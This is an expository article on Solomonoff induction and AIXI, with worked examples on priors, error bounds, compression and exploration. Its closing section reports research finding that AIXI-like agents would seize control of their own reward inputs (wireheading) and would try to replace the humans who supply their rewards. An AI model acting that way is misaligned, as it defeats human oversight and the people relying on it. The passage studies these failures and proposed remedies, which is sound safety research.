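# Optimal but uncomputable intelligence: Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the case for specialised heuristics

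## What it means to predict and act optimally

Solomonoff induction, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence will continue. AIXI, published by Marcus Hutter in 2000, is a mathematical agent that uses the same idea to decide what to do. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives AIXI's definition in one line. On average, across every world that a computer could simulate, no other agent collects more reward, but no computer, however large, can run AIXI. Human brains do worse on that average, more or less by definition, yet they can learn languages, drive cars and prove theorems.

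In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), "on average" means averaged over all computable environments, with a weight for each that the theorist fixes in advance. An agent with the best average can still do badly in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving car, which starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads and would drive far more safely than an agent that starts with none. That is why *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, one of the standard expositions, claims only that AIXI is the most intelligent *unbiased* agent possible. Brains are strongly biased, and people disagree about how much of the brain's success this explains. The disagreement is hard to follow without a few exact definitions.

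### Strings, programs and the universal machine

A bit string is a finite row of 0s and 1s. Almost any finite object can be described this way. For example, Shannon (1950) recorded the contents of a chessboard in 256 bits, four for each square, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*.

A program is also a bit string, which tells a machine what to do. The usual model of the machine is Alan Turing's, from 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule pairs the machine's current state and the symbol under the head with one action (write a symbol, or move one cell left or right) and a next state. Because the list is finite, we can write it as bits and give it to another machine as input. A universal machine takes any such list, together with an input, and does what the listed machine would do with that input. A laptop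 is an everyday example, because the same hardware can run tax software and a chess game. The idea does not depend much on Turing's design. Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) names Python, the typesetting language TeX and the game Minecraft among the systems that can compute exactly what Turing machines can.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine output x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A string of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a trillion, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and far too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

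K(x) depends on the choice of universal machine, but only up to an additive constant. If a program q lets a second machine imitate the first, then switching to the second machine increases any string's complexity by at most the length of q, which is the same for every string. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, expect this constant to be small for any reasonable machine.

### Beliefs, actions and rewards

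Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating beliefs in light of new evidence. It requires a list of hypotheses and a prior, which is a starting degree of belief in each. After an observation, the rule multiplies the belief in each hypothesis by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaled beliefs are the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation.

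Legg and Hutter illustrate the rule with a small game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads (0, 1 or 2) before the coins settle. A correct guess wins both coins, worth a dollar. Suppose the player is 90 per cent sure that the coins are fair and gives a 10 per cent chance that both have heads on each side. The first toss shows two heads. Fair coins do this a quarter of the time and double-headed coins always do. Multiplying each belief by the matching probability gives 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for fair coins and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for double-headed ones. Rescaling these to sum to 1 lowers the player's belief in fair coins to 69 per cent.

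The same game illustrates the loop in which AIXI and most other formal agents operate. The agent repeatedly takes an action (a guess), and the environment returns an observation (how the coins fell) and a reward (a dollar or nothing). A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and it is the best one if the coins are certainly fair. Chess also fits the loop. In Hutter's version the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment, so the agent may make many moves before the reward shows how well it is doing.

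Acting optimally means following the policy with the highest expected total reward. In the coin game, before the first toss, guessing one head wins with probability 45 per cent and guessing two heads with 32.5 per cent. After two heads come up, the probabilities are about 35 and 48 per cent. The player should therefore switch to guessing two heads straight away, even though fair coins are still more than twice as likely to be the explanation.

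"Expected" means judged by what the agent could have known. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note and saying no loses it, and any sensible player has worked this out by the thirteenth note. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, and it is also the optimal answer under every definition discussed here.

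Which of two policies earns the higher total reward can depend on how many rounds are played. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and stays with it, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000.

Bayes' rule updates a prior but does not supply one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, therefore liken the prior to the axioms of a mathematical theory. Data cannot always make up for a poor choice of prior. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the formula 2k, which gives 10 as the next number, but it also fits 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58. Because both formulas match all four numbers perfectly, Bayes' rule does not change their relative probabilities from those in the prior. Nearly everyone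 says 10, presumably because the first formula is simpler. Solomonoff induction, the best predictor in theory, turns that preference into a prior by giving shorter programs more weight.

### Optimal, computable, affordable

Discussions of AIXI often conflate three properties of a method. A method is optimal if no other method scores higher by some stated measure. It is computable if some program produces its exact answer in every case after a finite number of steps. It is feasible if a machine that somebody could actually build would finish those steps in time to be useful. Computability is a much weaker requirement than feasibility because it sets no limit on time or memory.

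Some perfect methods pass every test, including the one for Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. A player writes the number of matches in each pile in binary, one number under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of one, two and three matches (01, 10 and 11) are such a position. The rule takes seconds to apply, and Westinghouse built a machine that used it and exhibited the machine at the New York World's Fair.

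Perfect chess is computable, but the computation is far too long to carry out. The game has no chance or hidden information, and its rules force every game to end, so with best play by both sides each position is either a win for one side or a draw. A program could determine which by listing every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backwards from the results. This procedure both defines perfect play and computes it. Shannon estimated that with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120 variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, and a machine a trillion times faster would still need more than 10^78. Storing the right move for every position in a dictionary is also impractical, because it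 would need about 10^43 entries.

Yet Shannon thought a machine could play a good game, and chess programs today still resemble his outline. The machine would look ahead a few moves and then estimate how good the resulting position was. His estimate counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. Looking at every line three moves deep for each side would require about a billion estimates, which would take over 16 minutes a move at one per microsecond, and the machine would still play weakly. So he proposed following checks, captures and threats a long way and dropping pointless lines early. Strong human players evidently search selectively too. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess masters think aloud over a position, and in one such session the master looked at sixteen variations and 44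 positions in total.

Shannon also suggested that a program might adjust its own scoring weights based on the results of its games, though he doubted that the methods he could think of were practical. The strongest programs now learn their scoring from very large numbers of positions, combine it with selective search, and beat every human player. *History of Chess Engines* (2026), a short online history, traces nearly all the main ideas in modern engines to Shannon's paper. Nobody knows how far from perfect these engines play at the start of a game, because perfect play there is unknown.

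*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) compares AIXI to an idealised chess computer that thinks through the consequences of every possible move, except that AIXI does this for every possible action in every way the universe might be. The comparison conveys the scale of the search, but it can mislead because the chess computer would eventually finish. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) classes both Solomonoff induction and AIXI as incomputable, meaning that no program gives the exact answer every time, however long it runs. Legg and Hutter trace AIXI's problem to Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute for all strings. They add that even if someone supplied those values, the remaining calculation would still take an impractical amount of computation.

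AIXI is optimal only relative to a particular prior, or weighting of possible worlds, which depends on the choice of universal machine. That choice shifts Kolmogorov complexity only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can change AIXI's behaviour drastically, and that a sufficiently unlucky choice makes AIXI act very badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard, with the same warning about the prior.

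### Heuristics, specialised methods and the word "general"

A heuristic is a procedure that takes little computation and works well on some kinds of problem, with no guarantee on others. Counting the pieces in chess is a heuristic. It usually identifies the side with the better position, but it goes badly wrong when a player has given up a queen to force checkmate. A method is specialised if its success depends on structure found only in one kind of problem. Counting pieces is both specialised and a heuristic, but a method can be one without the other. The rule for Nim is completely specialised but is not a heuristic, because it never fails. Legg and Hutter describe a very basic learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, repeats the most successful action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner is a heuristic but is not specialised. It beats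 random behaviour almost everywhere, but it cannot learn something as simple as alternating between two buttons.

"General" can mean able to do many things, or it can mean using one mechanism for everything. Hutter uses the first sense when he defines the problem of artificial intelligence as building systems that solve a wide range of problems. Legg and Hutter use it too when they contrast Garry Kasparov, who would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it. A thousand specialised programs, with a switch to pick the right one, would be general only in the first sense. The basic learner with its table is general only in the second, since its single mechanism applies to everything but does few things well.

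Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence assesses the range of an agent's abilities without restricting how the agent works inside, so an agent could score highly with either one general algorithm or many specialised parts. They note that much of the human brain is set up to handle input from the human senses and is in that respect "quite specialised", and they are unsure how well people would score. The wide range of things people can do is not enough to show that the brain runs one general algorithm, nor are specialised parts in the brain enough to show that people's abilities are narrow.

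### Three answers

Researchers have drawn three quite different lessons from the existence of a perfect agent that nobody can run.

One view is that the ideal is a target that general learning methods will get closer to as they receive more computation. Hutter holds this view and calls AIXI a gold standard that practical general-purpose programs should aim for.

Another view is that intelligence is a collection of specialised methods, each of which works because it fits the structure of one kind of problem. On this view, the way to understand or build a capable mind is to study those methods and how they combine, and a single formula for perfect behaviour would help little.

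The remaining answer is that intelligence is the best use of limited computation. On this view, the proper standard is the best program a given machine can run in a given environment. Shannon took a similar view in 1950, when he recommended that a chess program use a strategy suited to the computer, which was fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, rather than copy human players.

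## Solomonoff induction, the best predictor on paper

Solomonoff induction applies Bayes' rule to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, not just the two in the coin game, and sets the starting beliefs by program length. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed four versions. One bases a sequence's prior probability on how long an input a universal machine needs to print it. The paper had few rigorous results. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, with making the theory exact in the early 1970s. In 1978 Solomonoff published a proof that the method's total error is finite. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff was also the first to introduce Kolmogorov complexity, as an auxiliary concept in developing his prior.

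### Feeding coin flips to a computer

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits, one bit at a time. Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008) describes the method using a universal machine that reads its program from one tape and prints its output on another, moving only forwards on both. If a fair coin flip determines each bit of the program, M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x.

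Any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), because every flip has to match. M(x) is therefore a sum:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. To avoid counting the same run of flips twice, Solomonoff includes a program only if removing its last bit would stop it from printing x. The weights 2^(−ℓ(p)) are the universal prior.

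*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) illustrates these weights with programs in the language C. A C program that prints 1s forever fits on one line of 28 characters. Legg estimates that a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. At eight bits per character, random coin flips produce the first program with probability 2^(−224) and one ten times as long with probability 2^(−2240). Both probabilities are tiny, but only their ratio matters for prediction, and it favours the simpler sequence by a factor of 2^2016.

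The longer programs stay in the sum. Legg traces this policy to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence. In Legg's example, a parent comes home to find a chair against the refrigerator and fewer cookies in the jar. The parent suspects the daughter and considers an unusually short burglar much less likely. Then the parent finds that the television is gone too. Anyone who had given the burglar a probability of zero could not raise it now, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero.

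If x is the sequence so far and x1 is x followed by a 1, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than one. Solomonoff fixed this by dividing by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x). For example, if M(x) is 0.10, with 0.06 for x0, 0.03 for x1 and 0.01 for the programs that print nothing more, the normalised predictions are two-thirds for 0 and one-third for 1. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cites a proof that the normalised version can predict some sequences that plain M cannot.

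The procedure doesn't need to identify the one correct program. Catt gives the example of the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, which begin the decimal expansions of both π and 355/113. Both expansions continue with a 2 and first differ at the eighth digit, which is 6 in π and 9 in the fraction. Until then, both give the same predictions.

### A worked example with three hypotheses

The full sum has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the only hypotheses are "all zeros", with a 3-bit program; "fair coin", with a 4-bit program; and "alternate 0 and 1, starting with 0", with a 5-bit program. Their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32.

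A deterministic program can represent a fair coin by copying the rest of its input to its output, because the input tape holds an endless supply of coin flips. It prints 0101 only if the next four flips are 0101.

Now suppose the sequence 0101 appears. Each hypothesis contributes its weight multiplied by the probability it gave to those four bits:

- "All zeros" could not have produced a 1, so it contributes nothing.
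- "Fair coin" gave the four bits a probability of 1/16, so it contributes 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256.
- "Alternate" was certain to produce them, so it contributes 1/32, or 8/256.

The total, M(0101), is 9/256. The alternating rule contributes 8/9 of this and the fair coin 1/9, which gives them probabilities of about 89 and 11 per cent. The next bit is certain to be 0 under the alternating rule and is 0 half the time under the fair coin, so the probability of a 0 is 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2) = 17/18, or about 94 per cent. Dividing M(01010), which is 1/32 + 1/512 = 17/512, by M(0101) gives the same answer. This step needs no normalisation because none of the three programs ever stops producing output.

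The table gives the same calculation from the beginning, with the beliefs rescaled to add up to 100 per cent (apart from rounding).

| Sequence so far | All zeros | Fair coin | Alternate | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 57% | 29% | 14% | 86% |
| 0 | 67% | 17% | 17% | 75% |
| 01 | 0% | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 010 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| 0101 | 0% | 11% | 89% | 94% |

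The preference for short programs leads to one bad prediction here. After the first 0, the method gives a 75 per cent chance of another 0, mostly because "all zeros" has the shortest program, but the next bit is a 1. From then on, every bit that fits the alternating pattern halves the fair coin's contribution and leaves the alternating rule's unchanged. If the fifth bit were a 1, the alternating rule's contribution would drop to zero and all the belief would go to the fair coin.

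### The bound on the errors

Suppose the bits come from a computable source μ, meaning that a program can calculate the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The source could be a fixed rule, a biased coin or a detailed simulation of the weather. A forecaster who knew μ would use its probabilities, and nobody could do better on average.

Solomonoff's theorem compares his method with this well-informed forecaster by squaring the difference between their probabilities for the next bit, at every bit. The expected sum of these squares over the whole infinite sequence is at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the source. The factor (ln 2)/2 is about 0.347, so if that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 347. A forecaster who always said 50 per cent about a source with no randomness would have a squared error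 of 0.25 on every bit, so the total would pass 347 before the 1,400th bit and keep growing.

The proof depends on a property that mathematicians call dominance. It is easiest to see from another definition of the universal prior, which lists possible sources instead of random programs. Give each source ν on the list the weight 2^(−K(ν)) and add up the weighted probabilities:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

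The list includes every computable source, so it includes the true one, μ. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as μ's term. Therefore ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x) for every string x. Hutter (2000) notes in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* that the coin-flip definition and the weighted list agree up to a constant factor. The same bound then holds for M up to that factor, which is the same for every source.

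The rest of the derivation is short.

1. For a single bit, take the logarithm of the true probability of what happened divided by the predicted probability, and average it over what might happen. This average is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from the truth. A general inequality says that the squared error is never more than half of it.
2. Add this up over the first n bits. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The total relative entropy is therefore the expected value of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)), where x is the string of the first n bits.
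3. By dominance, μ(x)/ξ(x) is never more than 2^(K(μ)), so its logarithm is never more than K(μ) × ln 2. Half of that is the bound. Since n does not appear in it, the bound also covers the infinite sequence.

If the alternating rule is the true source in the small example, the squared errors add up to about 0.62, well below the theorem's bound of 1.73 for a 5-bit program. The bad prediction at the second bit accounts for 0.56 of the 0.62.

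### A finite total without a deadline

The theorem measures errors against the true probabilities, not against outcomes. If the source is a fair coin, the method will learn to give heads a probability of 50 per cent, but a person betting on its predictions will still lose half the time.

A finite total limits the number of large errors. With a 1,000-bit source, the method's probability can be off by half or more on at most 1,386 bits on average, and by a tenth or more on at most about 34,700. Solomonoff infers from the theorem that the errors at individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of bits so far. This correctly describes the trend, because errors that stayed near 1/n would add up to infinity, but occasional large errors could still come anywhere, even very late in the sequence.

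For example, a source might print 0 for the first 2^100 bits and 1 from then on. Its program is short because 2^100, though large, has a short description. By the time of the switch, the method will be extremely confident that the next bit is 0, and it will be wrong. An observer cannot predict the switch by checking how much of the permitted error is left, because that requires knowing K(μ), and the observer doesn't know the source μ.

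Solomonoff discusses a more familiar case of the same problem, in which a system answers algebra questions until its errors are small and is then asked about linguistics. Its errors rise again. He points out that this is consistent with the theory, because a source that covers both subjects has a longer description than one that covers only algebra, and a longer description allows a larger total error. The guarantee still holds, but nobody could have used it to predict how well the system would do on the first linguistics question.

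The theorem also puts no limit on computing time. A program's weight depends only on its length, so a short program that takes a billion years to print each bit gets more weight than a slightly longer one that prints instantly. Even with unlimited time, no algorithm can compute M exactly. The description length K(μ), and therefore the size of the bound, depends on the choice of universal machine.

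The mathematics also has gaps, though they matter less in practice. The method's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one, which leaves room for exceptional sequences whose combined probability is zero. In *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) asked whether these exceptions could include any sequence that looks random, meaning that it passes every computable statistical test for its source. Catt reports that they can, for at least some universal priors. Hutter and Muchnik also constructed a different, non-universal predictor that converges on all such sequences.

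A more basic objection is that the theorem assumes a computable source. Sterkenburg describes a common view among Bayesian philosophers that every prior includes assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others, so no prior can be universal. Machine learning researchers make a similar point about learning algorithms, called "no free lunch". Computability is a very broad assumption, but Sterkenburg thinks it would be hard to establish that nature produces only computable sources.

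He replies on Solomonoff's behalf by comparing the method with other predictors instead of with the truth. The prediction methods that people can devise are presumably computable, whether or not nature is. He scores a prediction by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. A prediction of 50 per cent has a loss of 1, and a confident prediction has a loss near 0 if it is right and a large loss if it is wrong. Dominance then implies that, on any sequence, the weighted list's total loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's description in bits. This result needs no average over sequences and no assumption about where the bits came from. It doesn't guarantee that the method's predictions will converge on the right bits whenever some computable predictor's do. Sterkenburg says that such a guarantee is too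 much to ask.

### Prediction and compression

Log loss has a concrete meaning. It is the number of bits that a sequence takes up after compression.

Arithmetic coding is the standard way to turn a predictor into a compressor. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities that the file's first bit is 0 or 1. The sender keeps the part that corresponds to the actual bit, divides that part according to the predictions for the second bit, and so on. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the bits that occurred. The sender then transmits a number inside that interval, which takes about −log₂ of the width in bits, plus at most two for rounding. A receiver who has the same predictor and knows the file's length can make the same divisions and recover the original bits.

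The loss on a bit predicted with probability p is therefore −log₂ p. In the example with three hypotheses, the loss after 0101 would be 0.08 bits if the next bit were 0 and 4.2 bits if it were 1. The total loss on an alternating sequence, even one a million bits long, is about 2.8 bits, of which 2 come from the bad prediction at the second position.

Conversely, a compressor can be used to predict the next bit. The sequence is compressed once with a 0 added and once with a 1 added, and each version gets a weight of 2^(−compressed length). If the version ending in 0 is three bits shorter, then 0 is eight times as probable as 1.

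In this sense, good prediction and good compression are the same skill, and Solomonoff induction is equally close to the best at both. If a computable predictor with a 1,000-bit description can compress a file to a million bits, Solomonoff induction can compress it to at most 1,001,000 bits, apart from rounding. Catt approximates M(x) as 2^(−K(x)), because the shortest program for x has the greatest weight in the sum. Taking logarithms shows that the compressed file is about as long as the shortest program that prints the original.

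This connection led to a practical method of statistics. Gács and Vitányi report that Jorma Rissanen, who is credited with the minimum description length principle, based it on Solomonoff's work. Under this principle, a statistician chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description, counting both the hypothesis and the data described with its help. For the sequence 0101, the alternating rule needs 5 bits for its program and none for the data, while the fair coin needs 4 bits for its program and 4 for the data, a total of 8. The statistician therefore chooses the alternating rule and discards the fair coin. Solomonoff induction keeps both but favours the alternating rule by odds of eight to one, because its total description is three bits shorter.

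## AIXI, and the view that intelligence has one formal ideal

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that it cannot influence, and it receives the right answer after every prediction. An agent has a harder problem because its actions change what happens next, and it never sees what a different action would have led to. AIXI gives the agent's actions as input to the same weighted collection of programs, then searches for the actions that lead to the most reward.

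### Reading the equation from the inside out

Hutter divides the agent's life into m rounds, which he calls cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. The observation and reward together make up a percept. AIXI's action in cycle k is:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that prints the percepts o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when a universal machine runs it with the actions a₁ … aₘ as input. "Argmax" means the action that gives the largest value.

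The formula is easiest to read from the right. A complete history consists of the actions and percepts so far and one possible continuation. For each such history, the last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would respond to its actions with exactly its percepts. As before, shorter programs have more weight. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that get any past percept wrong. Bayes' rule would also divide by the total weight of the remaining programs, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* omits this step because it would change the value of every action by the same factor.

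The square brackets contain the total reward from now to the end of that life story. Multiplying this total by the weight and summing over the possible percepts gives the expected reward, apart from the missing division.

The maxima and sums alternate because the agent and the environment take turns. The calculation starts with the last cycle, where it averages over the percepts that could follow each possible action and keeps the best action. It then does the same for the cycle before, assuming that the agent will choose the best action in the last one, and continues back to the present. A chess program searches in a similar way, but it scores each move by the opponent's strongest reply, whereas AIXI averages over the possible replies.

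The formula leaves the horizon m open, and the choice can change what the agent does.

### Why planning leads to exploration

Suppose an agent can play one of two slot machines at each step. Machine A always pays 0.6. Machine B is either broken and always pays 0, or working and always pays 1. If the program for "B is broken" is 3 bits long and the program for "B works" is 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The agent therefore starts out 80 per cent sure that B is broken, and can find out for certain by playing B once.

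For a single play, A is worth 0.6 and B only 0.2. Over m steps, always playing A earns 0.6m. An agent that tries B first earns m if B works. If B is broken, the agent gets nothing on the first step and 0.6 on each of the others. Its expected total is

0.2 × m + 0.8 × 0.6(m − 1) = 0.68m − 0.48

This is more than 0.6m only if m is greater than 6. With six steps, both plans earn 3.6. With seven, trying B first earns 4.28 and always playing A earns 4.2. With 100 steps, the totals are 67.52 and 60. Each step of delay before trying B lowers the total by 0.08, so an agent that is going to try B should do so immediately.

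The agent explores because the maxima and sums in the formula alternate, not because the formula contains a bonus for curiosity. If the agent had to choose all its plays in advance, each A would be worth 0.6 and each B only 0.2, so it would choose only As however long it lived. Trying B is worthwhile only because the agent can choose its second play after seeing the result of the first.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, contrasts AIXI with methods that reward an agent for seeing anything new. AIXI seeks information only when it expects the information to increase its reward, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough.

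The agent can also decide never to explore. If it gave B only a 1 per cent chance of working, testing B would be worthwhile only with at least 149 steps left. If it instead believed that playing a broken B would also destroy A, trying B would be worth 0.2m and avoiding it 0.6m. It would then never play B, however many steps remained, and so would never find out whether its belief was right.

### A score for every agent

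AIXI compares its plans by their average reward over possible worlds. The same average can be used to grade any agent, and Legg and Hutter call the resulting score universal intelligence. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that a policy π can expect in an environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ

The slot machine example is a small version of this, with two environments instead of infinitely many. The table shows the unscaled rewards over seven steps.

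| Policy | Reward if B is broken | Reward if B works | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Try B, then play the better machine | 3.6 | 7 | 4.28 |
| Always play B | 0 | 7 | 1.4 |

Trying B first has the best average, even though always playing A does better if B is broken and always playing B does equally well if B works. AIXI scores highest on the full measure for the same reason, as long as the measure and the agent use the same weights and horizon. A policy's score is then proportional to the reward AIXI expects from it at the start, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests that AIXI can in this sense be regarded as optimal by construction.

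A stronger guarantee, like the limit on Solomonoff induction's errors, is not available. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows why with two examples. In one, the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. There are two possible environments, and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. The agent must choose before it can know which environment it is in, so every policy fails completely in one of them.

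In the other example, one action out of a very large number gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. If the correct action is an arbitrary string of 30 bits, there are about a billion possibilities, and in the worst case the agent has to try nearly all of them. By contrast, Solomonoff induction's total squared error on a source with a 30-bit description is at most about 10, because a predictor sees the correct answer after each mistake, while the agent learns only that its guess was wrong. No other agent could do better without knowing something about the answer, so this does not count against AIXI, but it does mean that the best possible agent can go a very long time without reward.

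AIXI also meets a weaker condition, Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This excludes very little. In the slot-machine example, always playing A is also Pareto optimal, because no policy earns more when B is broken. This would be true even with a horizon of a million steps.

Whether the score measures intelligence is a separate question. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents AIXI's universal optimality as a claim and says that proving it would require showing that its ranking of agents reliably ranks their intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses should be preferred. The choice of weights can reverse a ranking.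 If "B works" had the shorter program and a probability of 80 per cent, always playing B would score 5.6 and overtake always playing A, which would still score 4.2.

The score is also hard to use as a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, which means a program can approach the true value but there is no way to tell how close it has come. Genewein and colleagues warn that AIXI starts with no data, so a fair comparison with a trained neural network would first give AIXI all of the network's training data. Even then, a more specialised method might do better on a particular set of tests, though they expect AIXI to win eventually as the set of tests grows broader.

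### The case for having an ideal

Hutter's argument for a formal ideal begins by supposing that computing power is unlimited. Perfect chess would then be easy, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that driving a car or surviving in nature would still be hard, because nobody has stated exactly what problem the program should solve. AIXI is a proposed statement of that problem. As a definition, it can be useful even if no machine can implement it.

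Hutter thinks the lack of an agreed definition has held artificial intelligence back. He compares this to set theory, which was in trouble after Russell's paradox until mathematicians agreed on formal axioms. He answers people who think intelligence is too complicated for a formula by pointing out that repeating the rule z → z² + c generates an endlessly detailed fractal, and that chemistry arises from the compact theory of quantum electrodynamics. These examples show that a short formula can have rich consequences, but not that AIXI's formula has the right ones. Hutter accepts that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy, but his claim is about ideal rational behaviour. He expects AIXI to be creative and to learn to reason logically if that earns it reward, though he says most such claims still need proof.

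For Genewein and colleagues, a major attraction of the ideal is that it provides an upper bound on what any agent can achieve, regardless of how the agent is built. In particular, the theory gives a limit on how much an agent can learn from a given amount of data, averaged over the universal prior. Predictions about advanced AI usually extrapolate from existing systems and could fail badly if later systems work differently, whereas the bound would still hold. Genewein and colleagues picture machine intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the far end. But nobody can calculate how far any real system is from that end, so the bound is of little help in predicting how much improvement is left or how hard it will be to achieve.

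AIXI also separates learning from planning. Its predictor weighs the programs and its planner searches through actions, and either can fail without the other. An agent that never tries machine B might have underestimated the chance that B works, or it might have estimated that chance correctly but ignored the option of switching back to A.

It is less clear how much AIXI's predictor and planner each need to do. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant by Catt and others, predicts its own future actions and plans only one step ahead. It eventually behaves like AIXI, but only under extra assumptions. Genewein and colleagues take this as evidence that prediction could in principle replace most of the planning. However, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and others at Google, including Hutter, shows that one of those assumptions fails for predictors like Solomonoff's.

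Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has contributed little to engineering and has not been the main driver of modern AI, although they see the pretraining of large models as a rough approximation to its predictor. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide instructions for building a modern combustion engine.

### Proofs about agents that nobody can build

A precise definition also lets researchers prove things about a whole class of agents before anyone builds one. Muehlhauser and Hibbard call this exploratory engineering, Eric Drexler's term for studying devices that physics allows but engineers cannot yet make. One of their precedents is Turing, who worked out what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before anyone built one. They leave out the original AIXI, which could never exist, and discuss finite, computable relatives of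 it.

Their main example is wireheading. In 1950s experiments, rats that could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their own brains kept pressing it and stopped eating. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would also take control of their own inputs if they could. AIXI is defined to maximise the reward numbers it receives, so if it can set those numbers itself, it gains nothing by earning them in the intended way.

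Hutter thought that AIXI would probably not tamper with its reward, because an agent that drugged itself would soon die and lose its later rewards, though he also referred readers to Ring and Orseau. His view is compatible with theirs, because an agent loses reward by tampering only if the tampering shortens its life.

In a related result from 2011, Daniel Dewey found that an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace them with a mechanism that delivers rewards more reliably. As an alternative, he proposed value learners, which start out not knowing what people want and try to learn and satisfy it, using their designers' account of what counts as evidence. Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent can avoid wireheading if it knows something about its environment beforehand and, instead of a reward signal, has a utility function defined on its internal model of the world.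 He was thinking of people who refuse addictive drugs because they foresee that addiction would change their motives in ways they don't want.

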